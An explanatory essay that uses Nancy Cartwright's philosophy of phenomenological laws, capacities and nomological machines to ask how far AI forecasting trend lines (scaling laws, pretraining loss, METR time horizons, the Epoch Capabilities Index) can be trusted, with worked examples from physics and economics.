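# Phenomenological regularities, causal structure and how far to trust AI trend lines

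## Regularities, causes and the trend lines used to forecast AI

A phenomenological regularity is a pattern in what people observe, stated without any account of what produces it. Some philosophers of science think that such patterns are all science ever finds. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, argue that a pattern holds only while a particular arrangement of causes stays in place. Cartwright based her argument on cases from physics and economics, but it is also relevant to forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters now commonly draw a line through past measurements and extend it, often with no agreed explanation of why the measurements follow that line.

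Planetary motion is the clearest case of a pattern that was known before its cause. Between 1609 and 1619, Johannes Kepler published three laws based on Tycho Brahe's observations. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year, T, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, a. With T in Earth years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance, T² = a³. Mars lies at 1.524 times the Earth's distance, so its year should last the square root of 1.524³, or 1.88 Earth years, which matches the observed value. Kepler guessed that the cause was something like magnetism in the Sun, but the calculation doesn't depend on that guess.

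In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the same laws from a force of attraction between all bodies, which weakens with the square of the distance between them. For a light planet and a heavy Sun, the third law becomes T² = (4π²/GM) × a³, where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. Kepler's fixed ratio therefore depends on the mass at the centre, which is why Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different ratio. The force also explains why Kepler's laws are not exact, since planets pull on one another and no orbit is a perfect ellipse. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier used the force law to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot.

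For everyday purposes, Kepler's laws predict the position of Mars nearly as well as Newton's theory does. Knowing what causes the pattern becomes useful when something changes, or when someone wants to apply the pattern to a different system.

The regularity view of causation, associated with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, denies that anything further lies behind a pattern of events. On this view, saying that one event causes another means that events of the second kind always follow events of the first, and Newton's law is just a wider and more exact regularity. On the opposing view, causes are more basic than regularities and produce them where circumstances allow. Hume's doubt about whether past patterns give any reason to expect future ones is a separate problem for both views. A forecaster can put off choosing between them for quite a while, since even a strict follower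 of Hume will want to know whether a pattern holds everywhere or only under some local condition.

### Extrapolation and straight lines

Extrapolating means applying a pattern found in observed cases to times, scales or settings beyond them. AI forecasters mostly extrapolate straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor.

Take a flask with 1,000 bacteria whose number doubles every hour. The hourly counts run 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, and on ordinary graph paper they form a curve that gets steeper and steeper. The base-10 logarithms of those counts run 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9, 4.2. Each hour adds the same 0.3, so on a logarithmic scale the points form a straight line. In general, if a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every d hours, then after t hours

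log N = log N₀ + (log 2 / d) × t

which is the equation of a straight line in t, steeper when the doubling time is shorter.

Extending this line to 48 hours with a ruler gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ bacteria, which would weigh some 280 kilograms at a trillionth of a gram each. The sugar in the flask runs out long before then. The first five counts don't show this limit, but a biologist who knows what the bacteria feed on can estimate when growth will stop. Small errors in the slope also matter, even if nothing runs out. With a doubling time of 70 minutes instead of 60, the count after a day is about eleven times lower.

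### Four lines through AI progress

The oldest of the four regularities here is the scaling law, a fitted equation relating a model's error to the compute, data or parameters used in training. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error falls as a power law in each of the three, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range. In its basic form the law reads

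L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, C the compute (or the data, or the model's size), L∞ a floor that no amount of scaling gets below, A a constant and α the exponent that sets how fast the error falls. If both axes are logarithmic, the excess over the floor plots as a straight line.

The exponent is usually small. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the excess error by about 11%, and halving that error takes roughly a million times the compute. A company would therefore like to know what a large training run will yield before paying for it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) describes how researchers tune their methods on small runs and extrapolate to large ones, because repeated trials at full size cost too much. Of the more than 50 papers it surveys, 45 fitted a power law, and most left out details that another team would need to reproduce the fit. The slope also varies from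 case to case, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the scaling law "a local empirical model". It adds that the fit depends on the balance between model size and data, since more data helps little if the model is too small, and extra parameters go undertrained if there is too little data. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, therefore treats the laws as essentially a guide to splitting a compute budget between model size and data.

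The error in these equations is normally the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a very large body of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to do things like solve problems and act as an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The pretraining loss, also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, and lower is better. For example, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half in one place and one quarter in another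 would score 0.69 and 1.39, an average of 1.04.

Plotting pretraining loss against release date gives a second kind of trend line. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published such a plot in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that progress in training better predictors of text is the key to understanding the advance of AI as a whole. The plot shows the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found that the line had steepened early in 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of the two leaders of the 2020 scaling study, published a curve for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies' curves are not directly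 comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the scores, and that the measure leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining.

METR's measure, the time horizon, comes closer to what a user would notice. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. At that reliability, a two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

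Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from picking out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). Skilled people attempted most of the tasks under the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for the rest. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For every agent the team fitted an S-shaped curve,

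probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The last step plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date.

The first published estimate, from March 2025 and now out of date, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the first model in the series, had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. Six years at that rate is a little over ten doublings, which turns two seconds into about forty minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the models' horizons up or down together. The horizons also depend on whose working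 time is used to measure task length. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. David Rein, one of the co-authors, called the trend "extremely robust" over the period measured in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, but left open how well it would continue. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities had also become harder to measure.

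The fourth line is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Its purpose is to get round a nuisance. A benchmark that is hard today is easy in a year or two, so no single test covers a long stretch of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on one shared scale, and assuming that

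score = σ(α × (C − D))

where α here is a slope specific to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%; with α at 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and two units better 88%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no dates at all, yet when the team plotted the capability of the leading models against release date, it rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. That is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public index uses the same method on a rescaled axis. No logarithm is needed on the vertical axis here, but the relation to METR's measure is exponential: each added unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40.

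### Inputs and dates

| Line | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Loss on unseen text | Compute, data or parameters | AI companies and academic researchers |
| Pretraining loss over time | Log-perplexity on held-out text | Date | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for its own models |
| Time horizon | Human length of tasks done with 50% success | Release date | METR |
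| ECI | Capability score from many benchmarks | Release date | Epoch AI |

A forecast from a scaling law can be tested by experiment, because a laboratory can choose its position on the horizontal axis. It can train the same design with ten times the compute, hold the rest of the recipe fixed, and check whether the loss matches the equation's prediction. A plot against time doesn't allow this test, because from one year to the next companies buy more chips, find better methods, collect other data and hire more people, and the slope combines the effects of all these changes. For this reason, Raschka wished that OpenAI's plot showed training compute instead of dates. Ho and colleagues plot capability against both and get a roughly straight line each time, as one would expect while compute increases over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has the same difficulty separating causes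 around the arrival of reasoning models, when several changes in training and use came within a few months of each other.

A scaling law fitted to one training recipe may not fit the next, so a trend line can be unreliable even when it is plotted against an input rather than the date. Trend lines plotted against the date have the advantage of including the effect of new inventions, which a scaling law for a fixed recipe leaves out. This advantage holds as long as inventions keep arriving at roughly the old rate.

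Forecasters do not always keep track of which kind of support they have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, lists compute trends that "follow from hardware economics" together with scaling laws that "have shown empirical regularity" as inputs with real predictive value. The first phrase identifies a source for the trend, which one could check, while the second reports a good record. Ho and colleagues are more open about the limits of their own three-year extension of the capability line, which they call naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Training compute could grow more slowly, or AI could speed up AI research. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030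 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

Astronomers could use Kepler's third law for decades without knowing about gravity because the Sun's mass barely changed. But the chips, money and methods behind AI trend lines change every year. What must a forecaster know about what causes a trend line before trusting it?

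## Phenomenological and fundamental laws in Cartwright's early work

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Cartwright (1983) held that physicists' descriptions of particular kinds of system are often true. She thought the general laws that physicists use to explain those descriptions are false if read as accounts of what actually happens. Although she believed in causes, she did not distrust a pattern just because nobody could explain it.

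Her term for a description of how one kind of system behaves is a phenomenological law. Fick's law, from 1855, is an example. It gives the rate at which a dissolved substance such as sugar spreads through still water:

J = −D × (dc/dx)

Here J is the flow of sugar through a unit of area, dc/dx is how steeply the concentration changes with distance, and D is a constant that experimenters measure for each mixture. The minus sign means that sugar moves from higher to lower concentration. If the concentration changes twice as steeply, the sugar flows twice as fast. A fundamental law, such as Newton's law of gravitation or Schrödinger's equation in quantum theory, is a general principle that physicists use to explain many such descriptions.

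Cartwright follows physicists in calling a law phenomenological if it describes what happens and fundamental if it explains it. Philosophers have often used the distinction differently, to separate laws about what people can observe from laws about hidden things such as atoms. In Cartwright's usage, a phenomenological law can be about electrons or the energy levels of an atom. Kepler's third law is phenomenological in this sense, and so are the scaling laws for language models.

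### Why a law that explains widely may not be true

In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, the third essay of the book, Cartwright attacks what she calls the facticity view, the belief that laws of nature describe facts about what objects do. She thinks this view suits biology quite well. A textbook reports that American knife fish hide by day under river banks or among roots and come out at night. Some of the fish may do otherwise, but the statement is about real fish and is roughly right. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had argued that biology has no genuine laws because its generalisations have exceptions. Cartwright replies that physics does worse by that standard, since its fundamental laws are not true even for the most part.

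Her argument starts from how physicists explain complicated events. They break an event down into simple causes, apply a separate law to each, and combine the results. John Stuart Mill called this the composition of causes. The method only works if each law keeps the same form whether its cause acts alone or with others. But when several causes act together, a law that keeps its form can help explain their joint result but is false as a description of it. If physicists rewrite the law to fit that result, it becomes true of that one case but loses the wide application that made it useful for explaining. So explaining a great deal is no sign that a law is true.

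Cartwright's main example is a pair of bodies that have both mass and electric charge. Two laws apply to them:

gravity: F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

electricity (Coulomb's law): F = k × q₁q₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, q₁ and q₂ the charges, r the distance between the bodies, and G and k constants. Suppose that two one-kilogram balls sit a metre apart, each with a positive charge of 70 trillionths of a coulomb. The law of gravitation gives an attraction of 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons, and Coulomb's law gives a repulsion of 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. The total force is an attraction of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. As a description of the total, the law of gravitation is too high by a factor of nearly three, and Coulomb's law has the wrong direction. The mismatch can be far larger. Between the electron and the proton in a hydrogen atom, the electrical attraction is about 2 × 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational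 one.

A physicist will object that Newton's law has an unspoken condition, "if no forces other than gravity are at work". Such conditions are called *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", though Cartwright thinks "other things being right" would be a better translation. She agrees that the law is true with this condition, but then it no longer applies to the charged balls or to anything else on which a second force acts, and physicists want it to explain those cases.

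### Whether the separate forces exist

Most people who have studied some physics will answer instead that two forces act on each ball, each law correctly gives the size of one of them, and the forces add up. Cartwright rejects this as a metaphor: "Nature does not 'add' forces." In her view, people add numbers when they calculate, but only the total force, or resultant, exists. Mill had held that a body pushed north and east at once really does move the full distance in both directions. Cartwright objects that a body heading north-east is never travelling due north. If equal forces pull a body left and right, it stays where it is, and it seems odd to insist that the forces have moved it several feet each way.

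She admits that people's intuitions differ about motion, so she adds a case from quantum theory. The ground state of the carbon atom has five energy levels, which textbooks derive in three stages. The first stage uses only the average repulsion between electrons and gives a single level. The second adds the rest of the electrical repulsion, which splits that level into three. The third takes account of the electrons' spin, which makes each of them a tiny magnet, and the lowest of the three levels splits into three more. The level that split is not among the final five. So anyone who says that the electrical repulsion produces three levels in carbon is counting one that doesn't exist. Cartwright accepts that this level would exist if the repulsion acted alone, and that this fact bears on the explanation. But she points out that philosophers have no account of how a truth about other circumstances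 explains what happens in the actual ones.

The carbon case is a good counterexample to Mill's idea that separate effects survive as parts of the whole, but a weaker one to the idea that separate influences do. The electrical and magnetic terms add together in the equation for the atom's energy, even though the resulting levels do not.

Lewis Creary developed this distinction into a general defence in 1981. For him, laws of causal influence state which influences are present, and laws of causal action state what results from them. The law of gravitation and Coulomb's law are laws of influence, and both are true of the charged balls. Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, is a law of action. Creary also reverses Cartwright's view of forces, holding that the component forces are real and the resultant is only a calculated number.

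Cartwright has two replies. The first is that general laws of action hardly exist outside mechanics. Fick's law, for instance, leaves out the Soret effect, in which a temperature difference across a liquid makes a dissolved substance flow. Physicists can add a term to the law for this case, but they have no method that works for other combinations of causes. Lars Onsager proposed a general one in 1931, but Cartwright quotes Clifford Truesdell, a specialist in mechanics, who thought it had to be forced to fit heat conduction, viscosity and diffusion. Her second reply is that Creary has to suppose an intermediate influence, which she calls a "shadow occurrence", wherever causes combine, often without experimental evidence that it exists.

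David Spurrett observes in *Cartwright on Laws and Composition* that her first reply doesn't address Creary's main claim, because a law of influence can be true even if nobody knows how that influence combines with others. He traces the problem to Cartwright's assumption that a law is false unless it describes actual outcomes. The law of gravitation gives a force between two bodies, but on its own it implies nothing about how they will move. Spurrett agrees with Cartwright that such laws don't describe outcomes, but sees that as no reason to call them false.

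Rowbottom, in *On Component Forces in Physics*, defends component forces partly on historical grounds. Simon Stevin, who died in 1620, was already analysing weights and the tension in strings, so physicists had some notion of separate pulls in balance well before Newton connected force with changes in motion. Rowbottom rejects the view that components and resultant are both real, because the motion would then have two complete causes. Massin's *The Composition of Forces* (2017) offers a way round this problem by identifying the resultant with the part of the component forces that is not cancelled. If one team pulls a sledge east with 50 newtons and another pulls it west with 30, the resultant is the remaining 20 newtons of eastward pull. Dethier (2019), in *Forces in A True and Physical Sense*, argues that real forces should be tied to interactions such as pushes and pulls, not to the accelerations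 that actually occur.

A chair gives some support to this last idea. While someone sits still on it, the total force on the seat cushion is zero, yet the cushion is flatter than before. The two opposed pushes explain the flattening, rather than their total. Cartwright's case is therefore weakest in mechanics, where she chose to begin. It is stronger in fields such as the study of flows, where scientists can name the causes but have no general rule for combining them.

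### Covering laws and simulacra

Cartwright needed an alternative to the covering-law account, then the standard theory of explanation. According to Carl Hempel, its best-known defender, scientists explain an event by deducing it from the laws of nature and the circumstances. In later versions, the laws could make the event probable instead of certain. Critics usually complained that the account counts too many things as explanations. It seems to allow someone to explain a storm by the falling barometer, or a man's failure to get pregnant by his use of birth control pills.

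In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, Cartwright argues that the covering-law account counts too few things as explanations, because true laws that cover real cases are scarce. Her example is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters a material to the angle at which it continues. An optics textbook states the law without conditions on page 21, then says some 500 pages later that it holds only for materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In other materials, which Cartwright thinks are the majority, the light generally splits into two rays. So the law as stated on page 21 is false, and not even true for the most part. Physicists still use it to explain what light does in materials that nearly meet the condition.

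She also gives an example from her garden. Camellias grow well in rich soil, so she planted some in composted manure. The manure was still warm, and camellia roots can't tolerate heat. Many of the plants died, surely because of the heat. But there is no law that camellias in rich, hot soil die, and some of hers lived. Cartwright argues that even if a botanist worked out that exactly 62 per cent of camellias die in these conditions, the figure wouldn't show that heat killed the ones that died and rich soil helped the survivors, so an accurate statistical regularity can leave open which cause had which effect.

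Defenders of the account answer that the gardener's explanation is shorthand for one that uses a law nobody has found yet. Cartwright replies that a law nobody can state or test cannot be anyone's reason for accepting an explanation today. She adds that the missing law may not exist, since "God may have written just a few laws and grown tired." According to *How The Laws Of Physics Don't Even Fib*, a reply to Cartwright, Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had recognised part of this problem in 1948. Nugayev, in *How the Laws of Physics Can be Confronted with Experience*, supports her criticism of covering laws but rejects her conclusion that the laws of physics lie. One can indeed think that explaining takes more than deducing from laws and still believe that the laws are true.

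Cartwright's replacement is the simulacrum account, from the word for a likeness. To explain something, on this account, is to build a simplified model of it that fits a theory, and then to derive from the model a phenomenological law for the real thing. A pendulum shows the steps. The physicist imagines a point-like weight on a massless string, swinging through a tiny angle with no air around it. Newton's laws hold exactly for this imaginary object, and they give the time of one full swing as

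T = 2π × √(L / g)

where L is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre string that makes about 2.01 seconds, and a real pendulum comes close. The fundamental laws are true of the object in the model, the phenomenological law is true of the pendulum in the room, or nearly so, and nothing guarantees that the fundamental laws are true of both. Their value lies in giving physicists a small common stock of principles with which to build many different models.

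A believer in fundamental laws can reply that the corrections to the model come from the same theory. If the pendulum swings out to 30 degrees on each side, Newton's laws without the small-angle shortcut give a period about 1.7 per cent longer, and that is what a stopwatch shows. It would be strange for a theory to predict the errors of its own simplified models if it were true only of the models. This is a good reply, but not every correction comes from the theory. To allow for air drag, engineers generally use measured coefficients, which are phenomenological. Spurrett further objects, in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*, that Cartwright's conclusion doesn't follow, because a fundamental law that describes real objects accurately might exist even if physicists have never produced one.

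### Why Cartwright believes in electrons

Cartwright accepts many of the unobservable entities that physicists talk about, so she doesn't think of physics as useful fiction. Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, doubts that anyone has good grounds for believing in such entities. Cartwright also disagrees with Bertrand Russell, who thought that a mature science replaces causes with equations; she describes herself as "in favour of causes and opposed to laws".

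Her reason is that a theoretical law can explain by organising and simplifying many facts, which a false law may do very well, whereas a causal explanation fails if the cause is missing. If the manure was cold, heat did not kill the camellias, however well that explanation fits the other facts. Anyone who accepts the explanation therefore has to accept that the heat was there. The gardener can also check by planting another batch in manure that has cooled. Experimenters do something similar with electrons when they use them to produce a definite effect and rule out other causes. Her position is now known as entity realism.

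One objection is that nobody could run such experiments without theory. A physicist needs to know how charged particles behave in a magnetic field before a track on a photographic plate counts as evidence of an electron. Cartwright can answer that the physicist relies on well-tested causal claims about particular processes, which are much more modest than a universal law. The history of the electron supports this answer, since physicists went on believing in electrons and using them even though their theories of the electron changed radically between 1900 and 1930.

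### How far to trust a phenomenological law

In 1983 Cartwright trusted descriptions like Fick's law more than the fundamental equations, because engineers fit them to particular situations, test them there and correct them when they fail. An engineering colleague had told her that the available methods of statistical mechanics could not handle 90 per cent of engineering systems. Engineers analysed these with whatever methods suited the problem, often old phenomenological laws. Her belief in causes therefore does not imply that she would dismiss a fitted curve for lack of a theory behind it.

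She doesn't trust such a law in every use. Fick's law also holds only *ceteris paribus*, as the Soret effect shows. If concentration were all that mattered, the equation would perfectly predict how a mixture changes over time, but Cartwright states flatly that it does not. In an interview with Walmsley, in *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, she described the whole disagreement about abstract laws as a matter of "how big an induction you want to make". She was willing to generalise to more cases of the kind in which a model had worked before, but anything broader seemed to her a leap of faith.

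The best case for theory is that it can show where a pattern will stop holding before anyone observes the failure, as Newton's theory did for Kepler's fixed ratio. Cartwright's own example of Snell's law supports this, since the textbook's readers learn the law's limits when the author derives it from the electromagnetic theory of light. Walmsley raised a related objection, that Newton would never have united Kepler's planets with Galileo's falling bodies if he hadn't looked for a single order behind them. Cartwright answered that looking for unity pays off where unity exists and wastes money and effort where it doesn't. Astronomers have had both experiences with Newton's law of gravity. It led Le Verrier to Neptune, but when Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with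 a different theory of gravity.

The philosopher of science Roy Bhaskar gave a reason for generalising more boldly than Cartwright does. Experimenters work hard to isolate one cause from all the others. Bhaskar argued that this effort would be pointless if what they found existed only in the laboratory, so the causes they identify must also operate outside it, hidden by other causes. Spurrett takes up this argument and compares such a cause to a refrigerator light, which keeps its capacity to come on while the door is shut. He concedes that neither side refutes the other, since both appeal to the same evidence. Even if Bhaskar is right, a cause may not produce the same visible pattern once other causes join it.

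Cartwright's book is about physics, but its standard is easy to apply to AI trend lines. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe is much like Fick's law, and the lack of an agreed explanation is no reason to reject it for further runs of that kind. A line plotted against release dates is a weaker basis for forecasts, even if it fits its points equally well. An engineer who relies on Fick's law can measure whether the temperature is uniform, but a forecaster who relies on dates has no comparable condition to check. Cartwright's later work on capacities and "nomological machines" is about such background conditions.

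## What has to be in place for a regularity to hold

In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright reversed Hume's view of regularities. She treated the abilities of things as basic and argued that regularities appear only where those things work together in a suitable arrangement. The arrangement sometimes occurs naturally, as in the solar system, but more often people have to build it. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine, from *nomos*, Greek for law.

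She defines a nomological machine in the book's third chapter, *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, as a "fixed (enough) arrangement of components" with stable enough capacities, which produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. A capacity is what a thing can contribute by its nature, whether or not the effect shows. The definition repeats "enough" because few machines are perfect. Kepler's third law, for example, holds exactly only if the planet's mass is negligible beside the Sun's. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it completes its orbit of nearly twelve years about two days sooner than the law predicts. Cartwright's old bicycle is a much rougher machine, but it also behaves regularly.

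### Planets and batteries

Cartwright's main example is the planetary system. An ordinary torch battery, which she mentions only in passing, has all the same ingredients and is much easier to break.

Newton's planetary machine has two components, the Sun and one planet, and he treated each as a mass concentrated at a point. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would already be moving fast enough to escape. An alkaline battery contains zinc, manganese dioxide and a caustic liquid that lets charged particles pass between them. The battery uses up its zinc as it runs, so a bulb connected to it eventually goes out.

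The components' capacities must also stay the same. Kepler's ellipse depends on exactly how the Sun's pull weakens with distance. If the pull weakened slightly faster, the ellipse would turn a little with each orbit, and the planet would trace a rosette. In the battery, zinc gives up electrons and manganese dioxide takes them, which yields about 1.5 volts. Severe cold slows these reactions, so the torch dims even though all its parts are present.

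The arrangement of the parts matters as well. Cartwright remarks that electrical parts thrown together in a paper bag don't make a circuit. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second. If it stood still at the same distance, it would fall into the Sun in about 65 days, and at more than 42 kilometres a second it would escape. In a battery, a porous sheet separates the zinc from the manganese dioxide, so the electrons have to travel through the bulb. If the sheet tears, the electrons pass directly between the two materials, and the battery heats up without lighting the bulb.

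Shielding is the absence or blocking of outside influences that would disturb the machine. A steel can shields a battery, and Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, notes that batteries are unlikely to work once something has pierced their casing. The solar system is shielded because the nearest star is over four light years away and the other planets are light compared with the Sun. This shielding is imperfect, which is why Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

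The physicist Richard Feynman thought the discovery of Neptune showed how a correct law can lead scientists to new phenomena. Cartwright thinks it shows instead that astronomers had misdescribed Uranus's circumstances, because they assumed shielding that wasn't there. Feynman has a point, though, since Le Verrier could locate the missing planet only by trusting that the force law applied to it too. In a footnote, Cartwright concedes that astronomers needed some general assumption about masses attracting each other, but she doesn't think it had to be universal.

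A regularity also needs repetition. The Sun's gravity bends the path of a comet that passes once and never returns, but a single pass is not a regularity. The repetition can come from many copies of a machine rather than many runs of the same machine. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, give the example of a seed, which germinates only once, although gardeners plant many.

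Pemberton and Cartwright describe two ways of dealing with a disturbance. An astronomer can add the other planets to the machine, which makes the predictions more accurate but more complicated, and ties them to one system. Or the astronomer can keep the two-body machine and state that Kepler's law holds only if nothing else pulls hard enough to matter. Either way, the law holds *ceteris paribus*, which mainly requires that a suitable machine is working properly.

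Cartwright extends this conclusion to regularities in general by surveying cases. She predicts that wherever people trust a regularity and think they understand it, they will find a nomological machine behind it. She even counts the lever, a machine so simple that nobody notices its shielding. Counting such simple arrangements makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any situation has parts in some arrangement. The claim is harder to apply to the fact that all electrons have the same charge, because physicists know of no parts inside an electron that could produce this regularity. It is more convincing for the behaviour of complicated systems than for the properties of the simplest things.

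### How a capacity differs from a regularity

A regularity links one kind of situation to one kind of outcome, but the same capacity can produce opposite outcomes. Repulsion normally moves two electrons apart, but Towfic Shomar, who worked with Cartwright at the London School of Economics, designed an arrangement in which it brings them closer together. Both electrons start at rest in a tube with one open end. The repulsion drives one out into a magnetic field, which bends its path into a chamber attached to the tube. If the dimensions are right, it ends up closer to the other electron than it started.

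Taxes are similar. A tax on a product normally raises its price, but the economist Francis Edgeworth found that it can also lower the price. Harold Hotelling later showed how this happens in a model economy with many competing firms. With only one product, the tax always raises the price. With two products that affect each other in both production and consumption, a tax on one may raise its price, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how supply and demand respond. Cartwright says the tax has the same capacity in all three cases.

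Cartwright borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who observed that a baker bakes but a grocer doesn't "groce". A grocer does various things, such as selling sugar, weighing tea and wrapping butter, and no single activity is common to all of these. Similarly, she holds that saying one mass attracts another means that the first exercises a capacity, whatever motion results.

Humeans object that positing capacities adds nothing anyone could test. They argue that Cartwright's reasons for judging that something has impeded a capacity must ultimately rest on observed behaviour, so she could cite the behaviour and leave out the capacity. Cartwright replies that nobody has a record of behaviour that is free of capacities. People observe pinches that hurt and aspirins that relieve headaches, and even calling a stripe red partly means saying that it will look a certain way in normal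 light.

Her reply shows that ordinary descriptions are full of capacities, but not that every claim about a capacity is testable. She gives a better answer when she explains how an electric charge differs from her own irritability. Physicists can identify a charge without waiting to see it repel something. They also know exactly how strong its effect is and have rules for combining it with other forces, so they can predict what will happen in an arrangement nobody has tried, and the prediction can fail. We can't do this for irritability, so anyone can explain away a calm afternoon by saying that something interfered. Claims about capacities are therefore only as testable as the rules for combining those capacities, and in much of social science those rules are weak.

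### An economic model as a blueprint

Economists usually say that their laws hold only *ceteris paribus*. Cartwright notes in *Ceteris paribus laws and socio-economic machines* that the conventional regularity account counts this against economics. She argues that physics is in the same position, except that physicists can often build the machine needed for a law to hold, while economists mostly describe it in a model, which she compares to a blueprint.

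In *Models*, Cartwright (1997) works through one such blueprint, which Christopher Pissarides published in 1992. Pissarides wanted to know whether a spell of high unemployment makes later unemployment more likely. In his model, people work for at most two periods, and every job lasts one period. A worker produces 2 units, but an older worker who was unemployed in the first period has lost skills and produces only 2y, where y is between 0 and 1. Employer and worker share the output equally, so the employer gains 1 from most hires but only y from someone who has been out of work.

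Firms go on opening jobs until another one would bring no profit. If each generation has L workers and a job costs 1/k to open, the number of jobs J is

J = k × L × f × (1 + y + (1 − y) × f′)

where f is a worker's chance of finding a job now and f′ was the chance in the previous period. If workers lose no skills, y is 1, the bracket equals 2 and f′ drops out, so past unemployment has no effect. Now suppose that y is 0.5. If 90% of workers found jobs in the previous period, the bracket comes to 1.95, and if only 60% did, it comes to 1.8. For the same f, firms open about 8% fewer jobs in the second case. Fewer jobs then reduce each worker's chance of finding one, so unemployment persists.

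Cartwright lists sixteen assumptions behind this result, for example that each generation is the same size and that someone who has been out of work is as likely to meet an employer as anyone else. Her aim is to show how much has to be fixed before the model yields even a modest conclusion about how one probability depends on another. If an economist observed the same dependence in a real country, it would hold only while institutions and habits there kept conditions fixed, as the assumptions do in the model.

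The comparison with blueprints has limits. Cartwright admits that scientific models are generally too abstract to build anything from, because they leave out real materials. Hédoin (2014), in *Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines*, objects that economists often use models to learn about possible worlds instead. A model that explores how unemployment could persist may be useful even if no economy works that way. But a government that wants to act on such a model still has to find out whether its economy is arranged like the model's.

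### The banknote and universal laws

In her 1994 paper, Cartwright discusses an example from Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle. The wind carries a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square, and a physicist has to predict where it will land. Gravity pulls on the bill and air pushes against it. Neither force is mysterious, but mechanics has no model of the whole situation. An expert in fluid dynamics would first ask whether the bill was flat or folded, crisp or crumpled. Cartwright accepts that good answers might lead to a workable model in some cases but doubts that they would in most. Aeroplanes are different because engineers design them to fit models that already work.

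Cartwright reads Newton's second law, F = ma, as holding only if nothing interferes, and allows that something other than a force might interfere. Most people will reply that the wind consists of tiny particles, each of which exerts ordinary forces on the bill, so the law would give the bill's path exactly if anyone could do the sum. Cartwright says that this begs the question. Physicists have tested the law where they could write down the forces, and she sees no reason to assume that every cause of motion is a force of that kind.

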